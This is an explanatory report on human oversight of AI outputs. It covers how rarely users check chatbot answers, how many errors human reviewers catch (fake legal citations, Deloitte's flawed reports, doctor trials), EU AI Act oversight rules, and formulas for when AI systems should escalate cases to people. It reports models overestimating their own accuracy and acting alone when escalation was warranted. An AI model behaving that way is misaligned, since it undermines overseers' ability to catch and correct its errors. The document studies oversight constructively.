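Yazan and colleagues put a web search button on every question page and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they looked. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were somewhat more likely to check. The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to checking.

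Participants therefore checked mostly out of personal habit, and wrong answers did little to prompt them. People probably check less often in everyday use, since these participants had a search button in front of them and knew that an extension was recording their browsing. Unlike reviewers, none of them had a professional duty to check.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy either, although visiting other AI tools was. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund for India. No firm had, but a search turned up several that nearly matched. By the rule at the start of this section, a check is worth the effort only if it would reveal the error.

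### When people see the results

People can correct for a badly calibrated AI if they learn straight away whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of the same task. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

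One group worked with an overconfident AI and learned to require a higher stated confidence before believing it. In the first ten rounds, they judged correctly whether its answers were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. In the last ten, they did so 87% of the time. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, but by the end they accepted 92% of its right answers.

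Another group had an AI that was right more often when it claimed to be unsure than when it claimed to be confident. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other groups. People seem to find it easier to discount a signal than to treat it as evidence of the opposite, which may be why so many of Jones and colleagues' participants followed an assistant that had always been wrong.

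The task was much easier than judging a chatbot, because the AI gave a highly informative number with every answer and people learned the correct answer within moments. A chatbot's confident paragraph about a pension may contain no usable clue to whether it is right.

Skilled people also learn under more natural conditions, though they can err by relying on AI too little. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI teammates. On some questions, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. Teams failed to take correct AI help 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer because of an AI's suggestion 1.7% of the time. The rate of failing to take correct help rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs gave the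 same wrong answer as the team, apparently because the match reassured the players.

The share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. The players could see which AIs were making mistakes, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, so other kinds of practice may have contributed. After one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it, which stopped it from answering on its own. Most teams gained points by muting their AIs, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they would have with perfect foresight, and the teams that muted too early did so by an average of about ten questions in a round of 20.

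Underreliance is costly because the AI is often the better judge. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a user working alone is right 70% of the time. If a general warning leads the user to replace a random quarter of the AI's answers with their own, their accuracy becomes

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%

They would have done better to accept every answer. If they could replace only the wrong answers, and got 70% of those right, they would reach 97% accuracy. Some people reject good advice because they overestimate their own competence. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which such people tended to rely on the AI too little.

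### Why ordinary use teaches so little

Li and Steyvers describe learning with a rule that psychologists have long used for rewards. Let *v* be the probability a person gives to the AI's being right, and let *g* be 1 if it turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. The person's baseline trust then changes by

*α* × (*g* − *v*)

where *α* is how fast they learn. A person who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right has a lot to learn from an error, because *g* − *v* is −0.8, and little to learn from a success, where it is only 0.2. The rule also shows why trust stayed where it was in the experiments without feedback. If nobody tells the person what *g* was, they have nothing to subtract *v* from.

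A lack of feedback may be worse than that in practice, because people can fill in the missing result themselves. If an answer causes no visible trouble, it is natural to count it as right. The error rate that a user perceives is then

apparent error rate = *p* × *d*

where *d* is the share of errors that come to the user's attention. In the example at the start of this section, checking was worthwhile if the AI was wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time but the user discovers only one error in five. They will see an error rate of 2% and sensibly, on that evidence, stop checking. Since checking was one of the ways they found errors, *d* then falls further and the AI looks better still.

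*d* varies greatly with the kind of advice. Users notice at once if a program crashes, but not if it uses an outdated login system. Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary and career advice may take years to prove wrong, and that even then the cause is hard to identify. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is turned down can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Historical or personal questions may never get a clear answer.

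It is still unclear how much people learn from patchy feedback over months of use. Jones and colleagues tested only immediate, authoritative feedback and no feedback, in a single session per participant. An organisation can have someone who knows the subject check a random sample of the AI's answers and show users the results, rather than wait for outcomes to reveal errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, checking 100 answers would find about ten errors, even if users had noticed few of them. The sample has to be random because the answers that look suspicious are not necessarily the wrong ones.

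## How many errors does a human reviewer catch?

A reviewer is a person whose job includes checking AI outputs before they take effect. Nobody has a general figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch. Organisations rarely count the errors their reviewers miss, and many learn of one only when an outsider finds it. But courts and journalists have exposed many missed errors since 2023, and a few trials have measured how well experts do when the AI's advice is wrong.

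### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check that the cases they cite exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which AI led someone to cite false material. He had identified 2,334 such cases by 23 November 2026, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that the party used AI. The count leaves out fakes that lawyers removed before filing and fakes that nobody noticed, so we can't use it to calculate what share of fakes reviewers catch. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight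 over an old dog* (2026), believes thousands may have escaped notice.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted 207 American entries involving lawyers for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October.

The quarterly totals have recently fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. He largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall. If he is right about the cause, the decline doesn't mean that lawyers have become better at checking.

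An invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because free tools show whether a cited case exists. In a New York trademark dispute, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). He kept filing fake citations after the court questioned him about them. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, ending the client's defence, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

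In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Nobody repeated the clerk's check on the corrected version, and the judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

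Other errors take longer to find. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that she had cited fictitious paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted her own arguments. A tool that only confirms that a case exists would miss both errors, so someone has to read the judgment to catch them.

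### Deloitte's footnotes

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department had paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 for it. The 237-page report cited research that didn't exist and included a made-up quote attributed to a federal judge, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

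Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report. He first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. Deloitte's staff and the department had both missed the error, but Rudge knew the people cited in the footnotes. A reviewer without that knowledge would have found the error by checking each reference.

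Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In a letter to Deloitte, DEWR wrote that the firm had confirmed AI tools likely contributed to the errors. Deloitte had used the tools for work that included completing and formatting citations. The department complained that Deloitte had not attributed the errors to AI when it apologised.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. According to the Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge was less sure because the revised version sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more others. This suggested to him that the original claim was not based on any particular source. If so, when a footnote is invented, the claim it supports needs checking too.

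A second Deloitte report, on merging three universities in Western Australia, had arithmetic errors that a reviewer with a calculator and no specialist knowledge could have found. It gave the total of two costs, A$514 million and A$145 million, as A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. Deloitte had disclosed using AI for research, summaries and proofreading, so the wrong sums may have been human mistakes. The state suspended Deloitte from most of its government work for three months and demanded its A$166,000 back, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

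### Doctors given wrong advice

These cases came to light because review failed, so they can't show how often review works. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The trial's registration, reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44 participants, who were required to have training with hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating a model's output.

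Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, then accept, change or reject them. For half of the doctors, all six recommendations were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three. Patel, who writes the healthcare newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. He gives the loss as 14 points, although the difference between these averages is 11.6. The larger figure is probably adjusted for differences between the groups or cases.

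The average conceals how much harm each error did. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, and these were no harder than the others, the doctors' average score on them was about

84.9% − 2 × 11.6% = 61.7%

So the doctors resisted some of the bad advice, though it still lowered their scores considerably. The score measures diagnostic performance, not the number of errors caught. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct advice helping the comparison group rather than from wrong advice harming the other group.

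The study used 44 doctors and six cases on paper, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and it is hard to say how it would change in a clinic. Doctors might catch more errors there, because a real patient gives them more chances to notice that something is wrong. But they might also be less suspicious, because most advice in ordinary use would be sound, while half of the recommendations in the altered set were bad.

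*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, suggests that experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones but still miss many. The study asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The AI was simulated and the task was reading images, so these percentages don't carry over to written advice.

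### Why review gets worse as the work grows

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 2%, or 200, contain an error. If a team of reviewers catches a share *r* of the errors, the number that get through is

errors missed = outputs × error rate × (1 − *r*)

A team that catches 60% of the errors finds 120 and misses 80. If it spends one minute on each output, it needs about 167 hours a week, or just over four full-time people. Now suppose the volume doubles and the company hires nobody, so each output gets 30 seconds and the catch rate falls to 40%.

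| Situation | Errors | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 outputs, one minute each | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 20,000 outputs, staff doubled | 400 | 60% | 240 | 160 |
| 20,000 outputs, same staff | 400 | 40% | 160 | 240 |
| 10,000 outputs, a model with half the error rate | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

If the volume doubles and the staff stays the same, the team misses three times as many errors. It also catches more, 160 instead of 120, so a manager who looks only at errors caught would think review had improved.

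The last row allows for reviewers paying less attention when errors become rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Even so, a better model usually leaves fewer errors overall. In the example, halving the error rate would increase the number of missed errors only if the catch rate fell below 20%.

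The AI's draft also influences what the reviewer looks for. A person reading a finished plan checks the steps in it and easily overlooks a missing one, as the people planning camping trips with GPT-4 did. Sometimes the reviewer has nothing to compare the output with. Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's pensions, had no process for calculating a pension independently of its computer, and trained staff to trust the system's calculations. An error introduced in 2010 stayed unresolved for a decade and led to A$19.8 million in overpayments, as iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* reports. The system was a 40-year-old mainframe program, not an LLM, but staff who can't calculate a pension themselves would have the same difficulty checking an LLM's answer.

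Adding reviewers can blur responsibility, which the protocol for Qazi's trial, *Trust or Verify?*, lists as a possible cause of automation bias, along with time pressure and fatigue. The Los Angeles Times describes a California custody dispute over a Labrador called Kyra in which one lawyer's filing cited two invented cases. The opposing firm repeated them in an order it drafted for the court, and the judge signed it. The firm and the judge each had reason to assume that someone else had checked the cases.

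If two reviewers worked independently and each caught 60% of errors, they would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, or 32 of the original 200. But if the second reviewer trusts the first and finds only a fifth of the 80 errors left, 64 get through. The company then pays for two reviews but prevents only 16 more errors than it would with one.

### Explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether showing people why an AI gave its answer helps them catch its errors. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

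In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, AI explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon a wrong answer 12% more often. Coherent reasoning was a sign that the AI was right, but players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question. That is worrying for legal work, where the AI may have invented the quotation.

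A confidence signal can mislead in the same way. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues designed a display for a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. It showed the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence level for each case. Such colours help only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. When the humans and an AI disagreed in the trivia tournaments, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked hardly better than chance.

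Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* for moving effort from explaining AI outputs to verifying them, with qualified experts testing predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their position paper is about explanations that approximate a model's workings after the fact, so it doesn't rule out explanations that help a reviewer verify something. A link to the exact paragraph of a judgment gives the reader something to check, while an explanation of why the judgment is relevant takes time to read and may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

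### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in meals by swapping an ingredient, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's suggestions did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

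Later studies give less reason to have reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, including when the AI was right. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to get an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Accuracy was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the clinician first. This difference was not statistically significant, so going first brought no clear benefit when the AI's advice was mostly good. Clinicians' answers using conventional resources, before they saw the AI's opinion, were 75% accurate.

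Gor and colleagues also had teams answer before seeing the AI's answer, but no comparison group saw the AI's answer first, so their tournaments can't show that this order caused the low rate of overreliance. Skilled teams were especially likely to feel reassured when an AI repeated their mistake.

Whether this is practical depends on how long an independent judgement takes. A doctor who has already examined the patient can write down a diagnosis in seconds, but a lawyer who has to research a question before reading the AI's brief loses most of the time the AI was meant to save. If an independent judgement takes five minutes instead of one, the team with 10,000 outputs needs 833 hours a week instead of 167. Few companies would pay for that many hours on routine work, but some might for decisions that are hard to reverse.

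### Planted errors and review by risk

A company can find out its catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs. Suppose it plants 50 and the reviewers find 30, a rate of 60%. If they also find 120 real errors, the total number of real errors is probably about

120 ÷ 0.6 = 200

which means that about 80 got through. The estimate is rough, since with only 50 planted errors the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. It will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

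Planting errors may improve attention as well as measure it. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage X-rays for both purposes. In a 2007 follow-up to their study of rare items, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. This finding comes from searching images and may not hold for reading documents.

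Reviewing 50 extra items takes less than an hour at a minute each. Inventing realistic errors takes longer, and someone must make sure none reaches a customer or a court. Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them, especially if the results affect their pay. Telling them in advance that some items are tests should reduce this resentment and may keep them more alert.

Reviewing by risk means spending more time where an error would do more harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are high-stakes and contain 100 of the 200 errors, and each of these serious errors does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A team that spends a minute on each output and catches 60% of the errors misses 40 of each kind, which do 40 × 20 + 40 = 840 units of harm. If it spends ten minutes on each high-stakes output and ignores the rest, it might catch 90% of the serious errors. It would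 then miss 10 serious errors and all 100 ordinary ones, which do 10 × 20 + 100 = 300 units of harm.

The team misses more errors, 110 instead of 80, but losses fall by almost two-thirds with no extra staff time. This result is calculated rather than measured in a trial, and it assumes that the company can tell which outputs are high-stakes, which escalation rules have to determine. Customers whose minor errors go unchecked may object. Checking a small random sample of the low-risk outputs would at least show whether they contain serious errors.

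### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used to screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or help judges research the law. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

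These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 would generally not cover a lawyer's chatbot or a consultant's drafting tool.

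Training in how to evaluate a model's output did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from automation bias, which is a reason to doubt that awareness of the bias will help much by itself. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but it does require oversight to be effective, so a regulator could reasonably ask a provider for evidence, such as the results of tests with planted errors.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

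In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that most people can't do the oversight these policies expect. He concluded that the policies therefore do harm by giving a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails.

Suppose an agency will accept at most 50 harmful errors a year from a system that makes 200. It approves the system because it assumes reviewers will catch 80% of the errors, leaving 40. If they catch only 40%, 120 errors reach the public, and the agency should have rejected the system by its own standard.

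Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to examine both before the system goes live. In the example, a trial run with planted errors would have shown the agency that its reviewers caught 40% of errors rather than 80%, while it could still refuse the system. Defenders of oversight can point out that the reviewers still prevented 80 errors, that removing them would make matters worse, and that oversight is only one of the safeguards in the AI Act, which separately requires risk management, testing and an appropriate level of accuracy. These are good arguments against abolishing review, but Green doesn't propose that.

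## When should an AI system hand a case to a person?

An AI system should escalate a case when a person's review is likely to prevent more harm than it costs. The calculation is the same as for a user's own check, with *p* as the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* as the cost of an error and *c* as the cost of the review, except that the reviewer may catch only a share *d* of errors. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it escalates, the company pays *c*, and still loses *L* when the answer is wrong and the reviewer misses the error. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

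*c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

If a review costs £5, an error costs £200 and the reviewer catches every error, the company should escalate any case with more than a 2.5% chance of error. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the threshold rises to about 4.2%.

Published versions of this rule often leave out *d*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that a person who receives a wrong answer corrects it. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) makes the same assumption when it applies the rule to content moderation, and it estimates *c* by multiplying review time by reviewers' hourly pay. A company that used the 2.5% threshold with reviewers who catch only 60% of errors would lose money on some reviews. On a case with a 3% chance of error, it would spend £5 to save an average of £3.60.

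The formula implies that worse reviewers should receive fewer cases. That makes sense for routine work, but if an error costs £10,000 and has a 5% chance of happening, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors still leaves an expected loss of £200 per case. The company may then do better to improve the review or keep the AI out of such cases.

### Chow's reject rule

The idea of letting a machine decline a case is much older than LLMs. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that recognise printed characters, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites his 1970 paper for the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character if the probability that its best guess is right falls below a fixed threshold. Similarly, the Postal Service's address-reading machines pass illegible envelopes to a person.

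Suppose an insurer's assistant answers 1,000 queries. Of these, 600 each have a 1% chance of error, 200 have a 3% chance, 150 have a 10% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The table assumes the same costs as before and that reviewers catch 60% of errors.

| Queries the insurer escalates | Share automated | Error rate among automated answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.7% | £9,400 |
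| Those with a 40% chance of error | 95% | 2.8% | £7,250 |
| Those with a 10% chance or more | 80% | 1.5% | £6,200 |
| Those with a 3% chance or more | 60% | 1.0% | £6,480 |
| All | 0% | – | £8,760 |

Escalating more queries always lowers the error rate among the automated answers, but the total cost is lowest when the insurer stops at the 10% group. An insurer that judged its assistant only by that error rate would escalate too many queries.

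Developers need examples with known answers to set a threshold on real data, and a few hundred can prevent a lot of unnecessary review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies AI models that judge other models' answers and pass doubtful cases to a stronger model, GPT-6. With 96 such examples, the threshold had to be cautious, and the median share of cases escalated was 32%. With 384 examples, the median share fell to 13%, and the risk of error also fell, from 5.2% to 2.9%.

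### Would this person do better?

Chow's rule does not depend on who receives the case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one. If we ignore the cost of the junior's remaining work, it should escalate when its own chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the senior agent's chance of being right. With the same costs and a senior agent that is right 95% of the time, the junior should escalate when its chance of error is above 7.5%. This threshold is higher than the 2.5% from Chow's rule because the senior agent decides afresh and can get wrong a case that the junior would have got right. If the junior has a lot of expensive work left, it should escalate at a lower chance of error, because handing over the task saves the cost of that work.

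In practice, the person's chance of being right varies from case to case. David Madras and colleagues addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which introduced "learning to defer". Developers train the system on past cases along with the decisions that human experts made, so that it learns where the experts do better. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag extended the method in 2020, and some systems now use a separate model, called a rejector, to decide who gets each case. If *h* is the person's chance of being right on a case and *m* is the model's, the case should go to the person when

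*h* − *m* > *c*/*L*

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about each of two X-rays, while a radiologist has a 98% chance on the first and an 85% chance on the second. Chow's rule would treat the X-rays identically, but learning to defer, with the same costs, would send only the first to the radiologist.

Systems that defer cases to people usually assume that people perform equally well whatever mix of cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found reason to doubt this. They tested three methods for choosing which cases to defer, using a set of chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38–48% of those in the rarer class. Deferring these was sensible because the model had seen few examples of that class, but it can leave the class overrepresented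 among the cases the reviewer sees.

To see how people cope with such queues, the researchers asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. A deferral method had selected all the images for human review. Participants with an even mix got 75% right, while those whose images were 90% one type got 65% or 66% right. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, but participants who saw mostly smooth images did significantly worse on the smooth ones, classifying 62% correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group.

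This is the opposite of what happens in baggage screening, where people miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical ones. Their analysis of when people changed answers supports this, but it was exploratory. The participants were also amateurs who got no feedback, so specialists might do better. The researchers propose warning people that most cases in the queue may have the same answer. This would take little effort, but they haven't tested it.

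Telling a person that the AI has declined to answer can also affect their decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians first worked without AI. Some then saw all of an AI's predictions, while others saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions.

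| Treatment decisions where the AI was usually wrong | Without AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral was better than showing a wrong prediction, but it didn't restore the clinicians' unaided performance. They stopped giving extra unneeded treatments, but still missed more of the needed ones. They may have taken a deferral on pneumonia to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral meant no prediction either way. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had.

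Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a real system would defer less accurately. The clinicians also always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference. Even so, a company should measure *d* on cases that the AI has actually escalated, since a reviewer's record on ordinary cases may overstate how well they do on escalated ones.

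### Why stated confidence is a poor trigger

These rules all need an estimate of *p*, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the system how sure it is. In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, one question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A rule that escalated answers below 90% would have sent the right answer to a person and let the wrong one through.

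DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide when to escalate. The models made predictions about matters such as hotel cancellations, loan approvals and toxic comments, then chose whether to act on each prediction or hand it to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-mini still acted on its own about half the time when accuracy was only 53%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, acted that often only when accuracy reached 91%. A company that swapped one for the other could leave its reviewers with too many cases or too few.

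When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, they could infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 on one group of comments. Errors like these can lead a system to escalate the wrong cases even when it is well calibrated on average.

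Some models chose better when told how bad an error was. When the prompt stated that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also did more reasoning. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the expected loss from each option. It then chose correctly almost every time when it had the accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without it. So models can learn to compare expected losses fairly easily, but estimating the chance of error is harder.

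A model's internal probabilities can be more useful than its stated confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that on one benchmark, the judge model JEV 1.13 gave 1,155 verdicts with a probability of at least 90%, and 24 of them (2.1%) were wrong. These were 21% of all its errors, so escalating every verdict below 90% would have sent the other 79% for review. But on another benchmark, 6.5% of the verdicts above the same cut-off were wrong. A company that accepts an error rate of up to 4.2% could automate the confident verdicts in the first case but should escalate them in the second. It therefore needs to check the cut-off against known answers for each kind of work.

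### Other triggers

High stakes can justify escalation even if the system is nearly always right. If a wrong answer costs £20,000 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold error rate is about 0.04%. A company would need about 7,200 similar cases without an error to show with reasonable confidence that its system's error rate was that low. Most companies don't have nearly that much evidence, so they should escalate every case of this kind.

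An action that can't be undone raises *L* because nobody can correct an error later. This trigger can depend on the action itself, such as sending a mass email or deleting records, so ordinary software can enforce it without relying on the model's judgement.

If information is missing, the system should usually ask the user for it before escalating, since a question takes far less effort than a review. If the user can't answer or the answers conflict, a person should take over. The system should also hand over requests outside its scope, because more information won't help. For example, if a billing assistant is asked about a customer's will, the company has no record from which to estimate *p*, even if the assistant's reply is fluent. A person should also take over when a customer asks for one.

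When there are signs that a user may be in danger, the system should hand the case to a person even if it is unsure. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two LLM triage tools designed for patients on 10,030 emergency department cases. The tools rated urgency on a standard scale from 1, the most urgent, to 5. One tool underrated the urgency of 67% of the level 1 cases, and the other, which had extra rules built in, underrated 85%.

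These figures would be alarming if only a rating of 1 alerted staff. A trigger that fired on a 1 or a 2 would have caught about 98% of the level 1 cases with the tool that lacked the extra rules, because it gave nearly all of its underrated patients a 2. With the rule-based tool, the same trigger would have caught only 55%, because that tool gave the rest a 3 or a less urgent rating. The rule-based tool always gave the same rating when the researchers repeated a case, so consistency doesn't prove that a danger trigger works. The drawback of the wider trigger is that staff would also receive every case rated 2.

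### GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on ambiguous cases

Some cases remain doubtful even when all the facts are known. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise such cases. Minnesota hospitals must report 29 kinds of serious event to the state, and their safety staff have to decide which incidents qualify. The researchers used an LLM to write 5,074 incident reports from human-checked templates, so they knew the right answer to each.

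In 3,455 of these cases, the report contained everything needed for a decision. In 1,362, it left out a crucial fact, which the model could ask for. In the other 257, the facts were complete but the state's policy either didn't address the case or contradicted itself, so the right verdict was "uncertain", which would send the case to a person.

The benchmark's escalation measure is an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the 257 ambiguous cases that the model marked "uncertain". Precision is the share of all its "uncertain" verdicts that were right. With recall *R* and precision *P*, the score is

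F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

A model can't score well by escalating everything, because its precision would drop sharply. The measure counts only verdicts, since no person received any of the cases. The table's counts of unnecessary escalations are calculated from the published precision.

| Model | Correct verdicts, all cases | Ambiguous cases escalated (of 257) | Other cases escalated unnecessarily | F1 for escalation |
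|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 171 | ≈1 | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 168 | ≈29 | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 146 | ≈108 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 20 | ≈36 | 12.8% |

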